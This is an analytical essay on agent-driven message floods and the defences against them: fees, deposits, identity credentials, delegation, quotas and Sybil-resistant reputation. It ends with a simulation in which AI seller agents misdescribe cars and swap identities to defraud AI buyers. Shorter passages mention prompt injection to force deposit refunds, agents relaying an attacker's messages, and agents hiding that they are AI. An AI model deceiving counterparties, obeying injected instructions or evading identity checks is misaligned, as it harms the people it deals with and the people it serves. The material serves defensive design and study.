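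The researchers first found that customers got better matches when they described what they wanted in free text, interpreted by a language model, than when they filled in a standard form. They then increased the share of customers whose agents wrote to contractors for them. When every customer had an agent, contractors received five times as many requests, their response rate fell from 48% to 2%, and net welfare fell by 88%.

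These figures imply that contractors sent fewer replies in total. They answered 48 of every 100 requests at the start, but only ten when those 100 had grown to 500. If they had kept sending 48 replies, the response rate would have been almost 10% instead of 2%. The flood therefore did more damage here than in the earlier example of congestion, where the receiving agent could always examine 200 messages a day.

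The researchers then gave the agents money and prices, so that an agent could show how strongly its customer wanted a match. According to Strange Loop Canon, this resolved the congestion and recovered "most" of the lost welfare, though the essay's text doesn't give a percentage. The result supports charging for attention when honest agents cause congestion, but the simulation had no fraudsters or saboteurs and didn't test stamps or deposits.

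Some markets could avoid the messages altogether by having the platform match customers with contractors. In the same simulation, when each contact used up a lot of attention, central matching worked better than having customers write to one contractor after another.

#### Pay-per-crawl

Some websites already charge agents for access. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for websites, runs a service called pay-per-crawl that lets sites charge AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. A crawler's request includes the price its operator will pay. If the request meets the site's terms, the crawler receives the page. Otherwise it receives error code 402, "Payment Required". Cloudflare adds up the successful requests, bills the operator and pays the website, so nobody has to make a separate payment for each page.

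Cloudflare's private trial began on 1 July 2025, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare expands 402 payment protocol for AI crawler communication* (2025). In August 2025, Cloudflare made the wider set of tools, AI Crawl Control, generally available (*The next step for content creators in working with AI bots*). In June 2026, it added options to leave some pages free and to charge different prices for different requests (Cloudflare, 2026).

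There is a little evidence of how crawlers respond. Godberry Studios (2026), a small blog, relays one company's report that some bots stopped sending requests when they received the 402 code. If so, the price deterred those bots but earned the site nothing from them.

Shahidi and colleagues describe pay-per-crawl, which charges an agent for reading a page, as a way to make agents pay for the costs they impose on websites. Separately, they suggest that social networks may require payment per post, to prevent floods of low-quality posts and make posting a meaningful signal again. A fee for attention would charge an agent for writing to someone. An inbox could charge this fee the way pay-per-crawl does, by replying to a stranger's message with a price.

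### Refundable deposits

A deposit, which Loder and colleagues call an attention bond, lets the recipient charge only for unwelcome messages. The recipient announces an amount, and a stranger must deposit it for a first message to get through. After reading the message, the recipient returns the deposit or keeps it. If the message was welcome, the recipient can add the sender to a list of contacts, who need no deposit.

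Suppose the sender gains *s* on average from being read and spends *c* on writing the message. The recipient finds it welcome with probability *p*, and keeps the deposit *d* if it isn't. The sender then loses *d* with probability 1 − *p*, so the average profit is *s* − (1 − *p*) × *d* − *c*. Writing is worthwhile only if

*s* > (1 − *p*) × *d* + *c*

This is the break-even condition for a sender who pays nothing for an identity and whose deposit guarantees that the message is read. The gain *s* is *r* × *v*, and the fee *f* is (1 − *p*) × *d*. Two senders who post the same deposit can therefore face very different average fees if their values of *p* differ.

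Suppose the deposit is $1 and writing a message costs 0.2 cents, as before. An honest sender whose messages are welcome nine times out of ten, and who gains 50 cents from each one read, loses an average of 10 cents in deposits per message and makes an average profit of 39.8 cents. A spammer whose messages are welcome once in a thousand times, and who gains one cent from each one read, loses an average of 99.1 cents per message. Any deposit between about 0.8 cents and $4.98 would keep out this spammer without driving away the honest sender.

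A one-cent stamp would also separate the honest sender from the spammer, because the spammer gains so little. The advantage of a deposit over a stamp appears with a third, pushy sender, who gains as much as the honest sender but is as unwelcome as the spammer. The table shows the average profit per message.

| Sender | One-cent stamp | $1 stamp | $1 deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (*p* = 0.9, *s* = $0.50) | 48.8 cents | −50.2 cents | 39.8 cents |
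| Spammer (*p* = 0.001, *s* = $0.01) | −0.2 cents | −99.2 cents | −99.1 cents |
| Pushy (*p* = 0.001, *s* = $0.50) | 48.8 cents | −50.2 cents | −50.1 cents |

Any per-message charge high enough to keep out pushy senders also keeps out honest ones. This matters more as agents learn to write messages that earn their senders more.

A recipient who keeps a deposit also earns money from it. Suppose a message costs an agent's operator five cents to examine and is worth only one cent to them, but the sender would gain 50 cents from it. A perfect filter would block the message, but if the sender forfeits a ten-cent deposit to have it examined, both sides are better off. Loder and colleagues prove that recipients can therefore do better with deposits than with a free, perfect filter. The result holds only under certain conditions, such as when senders have a lot to gain and the filter would block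 most messages.

In *Investigating pricing solutions to combat spam*, Joseph and Thevaranjan (2008) compared stamps with deposits in a model of marketing. With deposits, companies selling more kinds of product could afford to advertise, and each made a larger profit. Consumers still received less unwanted mail.

### When recipients keep every deposit

This assumes that recipients return the deposit when they should. If a recipient always keeps it, the deposit becomes a nonrefundable fee, like a stamp, and at $1 the honest sender stops writing. In the example, that sender keeps writing only if the recipient returns the deposit for at least 56% of welcome messages.

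Recipients also have a reason to charge too much. In the model of Loder and colleagues, the charge that is best for everyone together equals the average harm a message does to the recipient. If reading a message costs the recipient five cents and the average message is worth one cent to them, the best charge is four cents. But if senders' gains are spread evenly between nothing and $1, a recipient who cares only about its own income would charge about 52 cents. About half of senders would then give up, compared with about one in 25 at four cents.

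Loder and colleagues give several reasons why a recipient might return deposits anyway. Returning one shows the sender that the recipient wants to stay in touch. A recipient known for returning deposits also attracts senders who couldn't otherwise afford to risk losing one, and senders with limited time will prefer recipients who ask for less. People who write to each other often may agree to stop charging.

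These reasons are stronger for some recipients than for others. A shopping agent needs offers, and sellers can go elsewhere if it gets a bad reputation. An investor whom thousands of founders want to reach can keep every deposit and still have a full inbox. Senders also need a way to check a recipient's record, which agents could provide by publishing the share of deposits they return.

As a remedy, Loder and colleagues mention sending kept deposits to a charity or the government, so that the recipient gains nothing by keeping them. But the operator would then have to pay for examining the junk.

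Deposits could also attract a new kind of fraud. *Attention Bonds* (Internet and e-mail policy and practice, 2008), by the email expert John Levine, warns of fraudsters who would persuade people to write to them and then collect the payments. Agents would make this easy to do on a large scale. One operator could run a thousand fake shoppers that ask real sellers for offers, then keep the sellers' deposits.

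### Senders who can afford to lose

A deposit deters only senders who expect to lose more than they gain. In the inbox experiment in the previous section, attackers who matched the required deposit removed its benefit, and those who doubled it crowded out every genuine request. A $1 deposit wouldn't stop the phishing emails that earned $1.72 each, even if every recipient kept the money.

Successful fraudsters may also get their money back. The probability *p* measures whether the recipient welcomed a message, not whether the message was honest. An agent that believes a false offer will return the deposit, and an attacker could also use a prompt injection to instruct it to do so. Operators could make this harder by delaying refunds until a delivery or a completed sale, but honest senders would then wait longer for their money.

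Deposits work better than stamps against sabotage. In the earlier example, a supplier buries a competitor's offer in junk to keep a $50,000 contract. Making that unprofitable takes a charge of about $23 per message. An honest competitor would pay the full $23 if the charge were a stamp, but would lose an average of $2.30 per message if it were a deposit and nine in ten of its offers were welcome.

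Forfeited deposits could also pay for reading the junk. At five cents per careful reading, one forfeited deposit of $1 covers 20 readings. If the operator uses the deposits to enlarge the agent's token budget, the agent can read the competitor's offer along with the junk, if there is time before the deadline. Because some messages may be designed to cause extra work, the deposit should be at least as large as the spending limit per message, which was ten cents in the earlier trial.

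Attackers may also pay with other people's money. Lim (2008) argues in *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam* that hijacked computers may make attention bonds unworkable. An agent with a wallet could be an even better target. Agents that pass on an attacker's messages, as in Microsoft's relay experiment, might also post the deposits for those messages. A daily cap on spending from the wallet would limit the loss.

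### Senders who can't afford the risk

Levine's example of an honest sender is someone in an internet café in Ghana or Nepal, for whom a two-dollar deposit would be a large part of a week's spending money. That person may have no bank account to pay it from. The expected loss may be small, but the sender still has to find the whole deposit.

The same applies to a small business whose agent requests quotes from 200 suppliers. With a $1 deposit per request, it has to put down $200, even if it expects to lose only $20. The agent that wrote to Bruce Schneier had $4.75, enough for only four such deposits at a time.

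A recipient can make deposits optional so that senders without money still have a chance of being read. The recipient's agent would read messages with deposits first, then use its ordinary filter to choose among the others for the remaining places. During a flood, a message without a deposit would have a smaller chance of being read. Optional deposits are also easier to introduce. If only a few recipients require payment, most honest strangers won't have set up a way to pay, and those recipients will miss their messages.

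A system could also let senders choose between paying a deposit and solving a computational puzzle. A person without a bank account could leave an old computer working on the puzzle overnight. But the puzzle would have to cost a spammer as much as the deposit does, or spammers would choose the puzzle too.

### Moving the money

Levine's other objection is the cost of the payment system. In 2008, PayPal handled about 500,000 payments a day. He estimated that if even one email in a hundred involved a deposit, the system would have to handle about a thousand times as many. Spammers would attach fake deposits, and rejecting a fake costs almost as much as accepting a real one. Some spammers might set up banks that confirm every deposit and never pay out.

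Processing fees limit how small a deposit can usefully be. If a payment company charged two cents to hold and release a deposit, honest senders would lose two cents on every message, just as they would with a stamp. Two cents is more than twice the amount needed to stop the seller of reports.

Charging deposits is much easier for a platform that already keeps its users' accounts, because it can record the deposits in its own books and settle the totals later, as Cloudflare does with crawlers. iLands could do this with the tokens its agents already hold. Email has no such central account, so the recipient's bank has to decide which other banks to trust. Asking only strangers for deposits reduces the number of transactions, but the recipient's bank still has to make that decision.

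Levine adds that any such system needs to know who is sending and who should receive the money. If it can identify senders reliably, he argues, it would be simpler to judge them by their reputation and leave out the payments. Loder and colleagues agree that reliable identity will have to be part of any realistic solution but don't think it is enough, because a sender with a proven identity can still write to thousands of people who don't want to hear from it.

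## Tying agents to accountable people

Message quotas and blocking both fail if a spammer can keep opening accounts under new names. Requiring every identity to belong to a different person raises *k*, the cost of an identity in the break-even condition, because the spammer then needs another person's cooperation for each new identity. A limit on messages per person also caps *m*, the number of messages an identity lasts for.

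### Why tests cannot count strangers

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) proved that it is practically impossible for an agent in a large network to tell which strangers are distinct unless a trusted authority vouches for their identities.

His model distinguishes entities, the actual parties, from identities, the names they present. An honest entity presents one identity, while a dishonest one may present many. The model favors the defender by assuming that every message arrives, nobody can jam the network, and nobody has enough computing power to break the encryption.

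Without an authority, a recipient can test newcomers itself or accept those for whom others vouch. A test has to demand something that one entity couldn't do twice at once, such as solving a puzzle within a time limit or storing a large block of random data. Douceur proves four limits on these methods:

- An attacker with 500 times the resources of the weakest machine that must be able to pass can present 500 identities.
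- If the recipient doesn't test all identities at the same moment, an attacker can present any number of them, because the same computer can pass the test again under each new name.
- If three accepted identities can vouch for a newcomer, an attacker who controls three can vouch for as many more as it likes.
- If honest entities test newcomers at different times, even an attacker with the weakest machine can multiply. With 300 honest entities and three vouchers required, it can win over three at a time under a new name each time, and end up with 100 identities.

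Resource tests therefore work only if all entities have nearly equal resources and everyone tests every identity simultaneously. If entities can vouch for each other, the number of vouchers required must also exceed the number of dishonest entities in the system. An agent's inbox can't meet these conditions, because strangers write at all hours, and some run their agents on a laptop while others rent a data centre. Storage tests are a partial exception, since a recipient can keep asking for pieces of the stored data. But an honest sender would have to give up most of its storage to stay recognised.

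The proof covers what an attacker can do, but not whether the attack is profitable. A test that costs a dollar per identity still adds a dollar to *k*, which can be enough to stop the seller of $20 reports.

Some systems implicitly depend on an authority. A service that counts internet addresses, for example, relies on the bodies that allocate them, and a change in how they do so can make the count unreliable. *On the establishment of distinct identities in overlay networks* proposes certificates based on machines' locations, which need no central authority. These could distinguish machines but not necessarily their operators, since one operator can rent servers in many cities.

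*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* concludes that trusted certification is the only approach that could eliminate the attack, but notes that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each entity gets only one certificate. In practice, somebody has to check this by hand or in person, and the certifying authority has to find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

### Moltbook's 17,000 owners

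Moltbook, the social network for agents, had no such check. It advertised 1.5 million registered agents, but its database listed about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per owner. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, is the source of the owner count that news reports gave in February 2026. A misconfigured database had let Wiz read all the platform's data. Anyone could register millions of agents with a simple loop, and people could post while posing as agents.

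The average is misleading, however. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Gal Nagli of Wiz said he had directed his own agent to register a million users. If those accounts were among the 1.5 million, the remaining half a million average about 29 per owner. There could also be fewer than 17,000 people if some of them registered as several owners.

Moltbook had a rule of one agent per human, but according to The Decoder, researchers found it trivial to bypass. They opened several accounts, used them to upvote their own posts, and got hundreds of agents to fetch material from outside the site. Wiz could count the agents' owners only because it had seen the database.

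### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential proves that its holder is a distinct human being, but need not reveal who they are. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) require that each issuer give a person at most one credential, and that nobody be able to use the credentials to trace what a person does across services.

The issuer could be a government, a company or a non-profit. To enrol, a person shows that they haven't received a credential from that issuer before, for instance with a passport, an iris scan, or the word of people already enrolled. The person's device holds a secret key, and the issuer adds the matching public key to a list. The issuer can record which passports people have used to enrol without recording which key goes with each passport.

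When a website requests proof, the device uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. The device proves that it holds a secret key matching some key on the list, without revealing which one.

The device also computes a number, called a nullifier, from the credential and the website's name. A person always produces the same nullifier on a given website, so the website can count that person's accounts or messages and keep them out if they are banned. The credential produces a different nullifier on another website, and the two sites can't match the nullifiers even if they cooperate with the issuer.

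Adler and colleagues expected AI to be unable to pass as a person offline or to break strong cryptography, and the system relies on both limits. But a person can enroll and then hand the credential to an agent. The proof shows that a person is behind an account, even if an agent is using it, and that is enough for limiting floods.

Few people had such credentials when the paper appeared. Worldcoin, a related system based on iris scans, announced six million sign-ups in July 2024, and the government of British Columbia was already issuing similar credentials.

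### Who authorised the agent, for what, and who can stop it

A personhood credential doesn't describe an agent's job. For that, the agent needs a delegation, a verifiable statement of who authorised it, what it may do, and how to withdraw the permission. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, build one from the systems that already let people log in to one website with an account from another. It has three parts, called tokens (unrelated to the units of text that models process):

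- A user token identifies the person, as in an ordinary login.
- An agent token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
- A delegation token, signed by the user, ties the other two together and states the agent's permissions, an expiry date and where to check for cancellation.

Suppose a florist's agent asks wholesalers for quotes. Its delegation might allow it to request prices and spend up to $300 until Friday. A wholesaler's agent checks the signatures and then the cancellation address. If the florist withdraws the delegation on Wednesday, a wholesaler's agent that checks on Thursday will refuse the order.

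South and colleagues want an agent's limits written in a fixed format that ordinary software can enforce, because a model may misread a phrase such as "sensitive data", or an attacker may trick it into ignoring the restriction. A model can draft the rules from the user's plain-language instructions for the user to approve.

The user token's value depends on the account behind it. South and colleagues allow a link to an email account, but an email address costs almost nothing, so linking a delegation to one barely changes *k*. A delegation linked to a personhood credential would be scarce. Adler and colleagues add that this link could reveal when several agents belong to one person without revealing the person's name. A seller's agent could then see that five low bids come from the same buyer. In Microsoft's fake audit, the agents could have seen that the three accounts confirming each other's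 story had the same owner.

Delegation gets harder when agents hire other agents, as they can on iLands. If the florist's agent hires a second agent, which hires a third, each step should narrow the permissions. *AI Identity* (2026) found in April that no production-ready standard lets every service along such a chain trace it back to the original person. This gap is serious because one unverifiable agent undermines the verification of every agent after it, according to a formal result described in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026).

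Cancellation is also complicated when two people have authorised the same agent, because one may withdraw while the other still needs the agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system that can cancel a single link in the chain of authorisation and keeps a shared agent's access in place while at least one independent authorisation is still valid.

### What agents can prove in late 2026

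The agent that wrote to Schneier about its attempt to turn $4.75 into $10 reported that "Identity verification blocked me zero times in twenty hours." CAPTCHAs, distrust of its internet address and rules about new accounts had turned it away first, and payment services were too slow for its deadline. This is weak evidence of how well identity checks work, because it is the agent's own report and its instructions forbade it to defeat such checks. The agent also complained that websites refused it in the same way whether or not it declared itself an AI, which gives agents a reason to hide what they are.

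Web Bot Auth could give honest agents a way to declare themselves. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes it as an emerging protocol that lets an agent prove its identity cryptographically in each web request. *Provable Authority* (2026) summarises payment companies' own systems. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the user signs a mandate tied to the contents of a transaction. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol authenticates agents to merchants. A third protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, standardises how agents check out.

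| Proof | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | The request comes from a particular identified agent | How many other agents the same person runs |
| Google's mandate | The user authorised this transaction | Whether the user is a distinct person, and whether the deal is a good one |
| Visa's protocol | The merchant is dealing with an agent it can authenticate | Whether the agent's messages are honest or wanted |
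| Delegation token | A user gave this agent stated permissions | Whether the user has other accounts |
| Personhood credential | A person who is within the service's limit stands behind the account | Who the person is, and what they want |

Standards bodies are still working on the gaps. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that agent identification was a recurring theme at the 127th meeting of the IETF, which sets internet standards. The sessions covered authorisation, software identity and how to trace delegation, and she considers most of these old problems that agents make faster and larger. The American standards institute NIST is at the stage of general principles, which Booth (2026) sets out in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. PYMNTS (2026), in *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*,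 reports that the official Doug Cossa said in August that the US government had no unified system across its agencies for establishing an AI agent's identity.

A company can register all of its own agents, but an agent on the open internet meets agents that nobody has registered. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, that this environment has no central governing authority. It therefore lacks the kind of authority that Douceur's result requires.

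Even with a perfect standard, the receiving agent would still have to decide whether to accept a request. Reyzelman (2026) argues in *Intent, Not Identity* that a website can learn from identity who is visiting, but not whether to let them in. In Microsoft's relay experiment, every copy of the attacker's message after the first came from a genuine agent working for a real person, and all those agents could have carried valid credentials.

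### A quota for each person

A credential alone doesn't stop a flood, because one verified person can authorise a thousand agents, and each can truthfully prove that a real person authorised it. The limit therefore has to apply to each person, across all their agents.

In the earlier example, an agent receives 10,000 messages in a day, 20 of them genuine, and can read 200 carefully. When it can't read everything, it picks messages at random. The genuine messages come from 20 different people. One person runs 1,000 agents that send the other 9,980, about ten each.

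| Rule | Junk messages accepted | Chance that a genuine message gets a careful reading |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 9,980 | 2% |
| Ten messages per agent | 9,980 | 2% |
| Ten messages per person | 10 | 100% |
| Ten per person, and the sender uses 50 other people's credentials | 510 | 38% |
| One per person, and the sender uses 50 other people's credentials | 51 | 100% |

Under the limit of ten per person, the agent can read everything until more than 18 people's credentials are sending junk. Under a limit of one, it can do so until more than 180 are. Honest strangers seldom need to write to the same agent ten times a day, so the lower limit would inconvenience them little.

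If the thousand agents all write in the same second, each might find that the person still has a place left, so the recipient has to reserve a place before it accepts a message. *Provable Authority* proposes a similar step for spending limits, in which the system sets aside part of the total before it issues a single-use permission.

Unlinkability is a bigger problem. If the quota applies to each inbox separately, one person can stay within it and still write to a million inboxes. If 10,000 people write to the same million inboxes, each inbox receives 10,000 messages a day. A mail platform could instead apply one quota to all of a person's messages to strangers on the platform. This limit would be stronger, but people would lose some privacy because the platform could link all those messages to one pseudonym.

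A quota per person also can't stop a flood that comes from many people, as Jeff Sebo's 40 iLands emails may have done.

### Rented and stolen credentials

A sender who wants to exceed the quota can pay other people for the use of their credentials. Services already pass websites' CAPTCHAs to human workers for a fraction of a cent each, and Adler and colleagues expect similar "authentication farms" if services don't limit how often a person can use a credential. With a limit, a rented credential is worth only as much as the messages it lets the sender send.

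Suppose a mail platform allows ten messages a day to strangers, so a credential rented for 30 days allows 300 messages. The seller of $20 reports makes 0.8 cents per message before paying for identity, so this seller would lose money by renting a credential for more than $2.40 a month. The phishing emails from the 2024 experiment earned about $1.68 each after the cost of writing, so a phisher could pay up to $504. If the platform blocks the credential after 20 messages, the phisher could pay only about $34, but plenty of people might rent out their credentials for less than that.

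Adler and colleagues reply that a person who has only one credential and lends it to a phisher loses access to the platform when the phisher is banned. This risk deters people less if they never use the platform. They add that short expiry dates and repeated checks that the original holder still has the credential make a rented or stolen one less useful.

A saboteur can also send a smaller flood. The supplier in the earlier example sent 1,999 junk messages to protect a $500 contract. With a quota of ten messages per person and credentials rented at $5 each, this would cost about $1,000 for an expected gain of $450. But sending 450 messages through 45 credentials would cost about $226 for an expected gain of $278. With a quota of one message per person, no flood of any size would be profitable at that rental price.

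### People without documents

About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite, and refugees may have trouble getting or keeping a credential based on such a document. If receiving agents ignored messages from unverified strangers, these people couldn't reach them.

Issuers can also use biometrics or vouching as evidence. Nearly everyone has fingerprints or irises, but many civil liberties groups object to collecting them. Vouching requires no document, but someone with several separate circles of friends might obtain several credentials.

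A receiving agent can make credentials optional, as it can with deposits, but people who can't get one are still at a disadvantage. Adler and colleagues point out that when trustworthy people have a reason to verify, others start to treat a missing credential as a warning. Someone who can't get one would then seem to have something to hide.

### Surveillance

The cryptography prevents websites and issuers from using the credential itself to link a person's activities, but they can still use browser tracking or anything else the person reveals. A dishonest website could also ask for a photo of a passport and pretend that the credential requires it. A hostile government could refuse credentials to dissidents, which no zero-knowledge proof can prevent.

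Delegation can reveal more about a person than a personhood credential does, because its user token may name them. If every recipient checks the token with one central login provider, that provider can also record whom the agent contacts. As an alternative, South and colleagues suggest credentials that disclose only selected facts, though these need more work to cancel and renew at scale.

Full anonymity also leaves someone whom an agent has cheated with no one to sue, although a website can still ban the agent's pseudonym. An agent that reads unsolicited mail needs only to count senders, while an agent about to pay a $10,000 deposit may reasonably ask for the recipient's name.

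### Reasons to have several identities

A person may want separate agents for work and private life, or a pseudonym for political writing that nobody can connect to either. A single worldwide credential would also let its issuer shut people out. Adler and colleagues therefore favour several issuers, each limited to one credential per person. If a mail service accepts three issuers, a determined sender can send 30 messages a day instead of 10, and the agent in the example above could still read everything.

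Companies need different treatment because they often have good reasons to contact many people. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) reports that GLEIF, which oversees a worldwide system of company identifiers, is among the organisations building ways to verify agents. But a sender who can register companies cheaply could get a new quota with each one. A receiving agent could instead give everyone the same small free quota and ask for a refundable deposit on each message beyond it. A company could then write to more people by risking its deposits, and a verified stranger with no money could still send one message.

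## Reputation when new identities are cheap

A credential can show that a stranger is a distinct person, but an agent choosing among sellers also needs information about how they treated earlier customers. Reputation systems provide this by scoring sellers on their past behaviour. In the break-even condition, a bad score lowers *q*, the chance of being read, and a good score that takes time to earn raises *k*, the cost of an identity. Neither effect lasts if a seller can drop a bad name and open a new one for free.

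### Why honest newcomers pay

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, study this with a simple game. In each round, players meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get one point each. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets two points, and the cooperator loses one. Two cheats get nothing. Some players leave after every round and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up what each name has done so far.

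If names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who misbehaved in the previous round. Almost nobody then cheats, and the average player earns close to one point per round. If new names are free, a player can cheat, keep the extra point and return in the next round as a newcomer.

If players deter cheating by threatening to stop cooperating with everyone after a single offence, one mistake or one person who enjoys spoiling the game ends cooperation permanently. Cooperation is sturdier if newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players, who sometimes cheat them and keep their good standing. If a tenth of the players leave each round, established players must cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings to make changing names unprofitable. The average payoff falls from 1 to about 0.95, and newcomers bear the loss.

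Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes. An established name has to be worth more than a new one, by enough that nobody gains by starting again. The least wasteful way to create that difference is to transfer value from newcomers to established players. Restricting newcomers to small deals wastes more, because nobody receives what the newcomers give up.

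Traders in real markets impose dues on newcomers in various ways. An eBay seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before shipping, but ship to a known buyer at once. When people traded cards for the game Magic online, the trader without a reputation had to send a card first.

The form of newcomers' dues affects which agents they deter from cheating. Suppose a seller can gain $20 by cheating once, after which its name is worthless. If buyers pay new sellers $3 less on each of their first ten orders, starting again costs $30, so an established seller won't cheat. But a fraudster who uses each name only once still makes $17 every time. If buyers pay new sellers only after delivery, that fraudster gets nothing, but an honest newcomer risks not being paid.

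An entry fee for each new name is simpler, but it hurts poor players more than rich ones. In Friedman and Resnick's example, it hurts them 100 times as much. Cheating gains a player one point, so a fee large enough to deter a rich player must feel like a loss of at least 100 points to a poor one. Because a tenth of players leave each round, a poor player can expect only about ten points from the whole game and will stay out. Friedman and Resnick preferred to give each person a single, irreplaceable pseudonym in each community, an idea similar to the later personhood credential.

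### Trust that starts from someone you know

A cheat with many identities can also use them to vouch for each other. In 2005, Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that a large class of reputation rules, called symmetric rules, can't withstand this. Traupman defines a rule as symmetric if its scores stay the same when someone relabels the participants. The scores therefore depend only on the pattern of who vouches for whom. PageRank, the method that made Google's search engine famous, is symmetric.

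A symmetric reputation rule, which scores participants only by the pattern of who vouches for whom, is vulnerable to copying. Suppose a market has 1,000 participants, and a fraudster opens 1,000 accounts that vouch for each other in exactly the same pattern. One of the fakes is then a copy of the market's most trusted participant, and the rule has to give both the same score because nothing in the pattern distinguishes them. Loiseau (2016) gives a stronger result in the lecture slides *Network Economics*, that no symmetric rule can reliably protect its rankings even if the attacker may add only one account. The slides follow a textbook chapter by Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011), *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*.

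A rule can avoid this result by starting from a particular participant, such as the buyer who wants to know whom to trust. Suppose a buyer's agent trusts a printer with $50 and a courier with $30. The printer trusts a paper supplier with $20, and the courier trusts the same supplier with $10. If each amount limits how much trust can flow along that link, at most $30 can flow from the buyer to the supplier, and this maximum flow is the supplier's score.

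A fraudster has done one honest job for the courier, who now trusts the fraudster's account with $5. The fraudster then opens 100 more accounts, and each of the 101 accounts vouches for every other for $1,000.

| Account | Number of accounts vouching for it | Flow from the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Paper supplier | 2 | $30 |
| Fraudster's first account, before the fakes | 1 | $5 |
| Fraudster's first account, after the fakes | 101 | $5 |
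| Any of the 100 fakes | 100 | $5 |

If the buyer's agent counts endorsements, the fraudster now easily outscores the supplier. The fakes add nothing to the fraudster's score if the agent measures flow instead, because every route from the buyer to them goes through the courier's $5 link. To raise that score, the fraudster has to earn more trust from honest participants.

Loiseau says that maximum flow protects scores but not rankings. An attacker on the route to a competitor can stop vouching for it, which lowers the competitor's score and may lift the attacker above it. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) say in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that maximum flow protects both, but this example suggests that Loiseau is right.

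Stannat and colleagues found the other gap, which matters more for floods. No fake can score above $5, but each of the 101 accounts scores $5. If the buyer's agent treats them as separate sellers and risks $5 on each, it can lose $505. A flow score therefore protects an agent that picks one seller, but an agent that deals with many must also track the trust it has already used.

Many reputation systems in use have no proof that they resist manipulation. *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) compares this situation to cryptography before it had formal foundations. Their operators keep the algorithms secret, avoid high-stakes uses or look for other clues about who is malicious. The paper proposes a system with a proven guarantee that holds even under very pessimistic assumptions.

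### A used-car market with one fraudster

In *Agent Bazaar* (May 2026), Karten, Crow and Jin tested how well AI buyers cope with a seller who keeps changing names. In their simulation, 12 sellers offer used cars to 12 buyers over 50 steps. Each car is in poor, fair, good or mint condition. The seller knows the condition and describes the car in writing, but the buyer learns its actual condition only after paying.

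At each step, a buyer sees up to five random listings with their prices and the sellers' scores, along with its own last ten purchases. It may bid on one car or pass. The buyer's gain is the car's true value minus the price. A mint car is worth up to $50,000 and a poor one $5,000, so a buyer who pays $45,000 for a poor car described as mint loses $40,000.

After each purchase, the buyer votes the seller up or down, or abstains, depending on how accurate the description was. A seller's score is the share of its last ten votes that were positive. Buyers don't see sellers' names, so they can't simply avoid a seller that cheated them.

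One fraudster runs *K* of the 12 sellers. All of its cars are in poor condition, and it advertises them as better. Each identity writes in its own style, such as formal, casual or technical, so the listings don't look alike. When an identity's score falls below 0.3, the fraudster retires it and opens a new one with a score of 0.8.

All the sellers ran on Gemini 3 Flash. Karten and colleagues tried Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4 as buyers. With *K* at 3, the fraudster took less than 5% of all revenue whichever model did the buying. With *K* at 9, its share was between 10% and 17%, lowest with Gemini buyers. The fraudster ran three quarters of the sellers in that case, so the buyers clearly noticed something.

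Trade suffered more. Buyers made about ten bids per step when *K* was 3 but only six when it was 9, as they passed on more listings. The drop also reflects a shortage of cars from honest sellers, whose number had fallen from nine to three.

Karten and colleagues ran each setting only three times, with different random seeds. Three runs are enough to show that more fake sellers did more harm, but small differences between the buyer models could be due to chance.

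#### A fresh name beats an imperfect record

Honest sellers kept almost perfect scores, while the fraudster's fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. A buyer who rejected everyone below 0.7 would have avoided many of the bad cars, but the buyers didn't use the difference in scores consistently.

Even a strict cutoff would have missed the new identities. A fraudster who drops to 0.29 and returns under a new name at 0.8 gains about half the scale without earning it. The new name also scores higher than an honest seller with three negative votes out of ten, who has 0.7. Friedman and Resnick's dues are meant to prevent this. If new names started at 0.3, the fraudster would gain almost nothing by replacing one, but every honest newcomer would start out looking like a fraud.

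Karten and colleagues didn't vary the starting score, so the experiment can't show how much of the fraud depended on it. The fraudster also followed a fixed rule, keeping each identity until its score dropped below 0.3. A cleverer fraudster would switch as soon as a new identity looked better than the old one. On the other hand, a fraudster in a real market would usually have to pay at least a little for each new identity.

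#### A sceptical prompt and a trained buyer

The researchers then gave buyers a set of instructions they call the Skeptical Guardian. It lists the normal price range for each condition, from $2,500–$9,000 for a poor car to $42,500–$50,000 for a mint one. It also warns that some sellers lie, and tells the buyer to weigh the description against the price, the seller's score and its own past purchases.

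With Gemini buyers and *K* at 6, these instructions cut the fraudster's share of revenue by roughly 30%, so a share of 10% would become 7%. The number of trades stayed about the same. Buyers had been losing heavily on average and now came close to breaking even, which is a large improvement but only about as good as not buying a car at all.

Karten and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, by rewarding it for detecting fraud, making good purchases and keeping the market healthy. Training ran for seven rounds of 16 simulated markets, each with one trained buyer and 11 untrained ones. As the model improved, they raised *K* from 3 to about 7.

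The model detected the fraudster's identities 88% of the time before training and 92% afterwards, and it bought from them 11% of the time. The four-point gain is modest, because the model was already good at this and its detection rate moved between 87% and 95% during training. The gain held up as the market became mostly fraudulent. But the model bought from honest sellers only 17% to 33% of the time, so some of its safety probably came from buying less.

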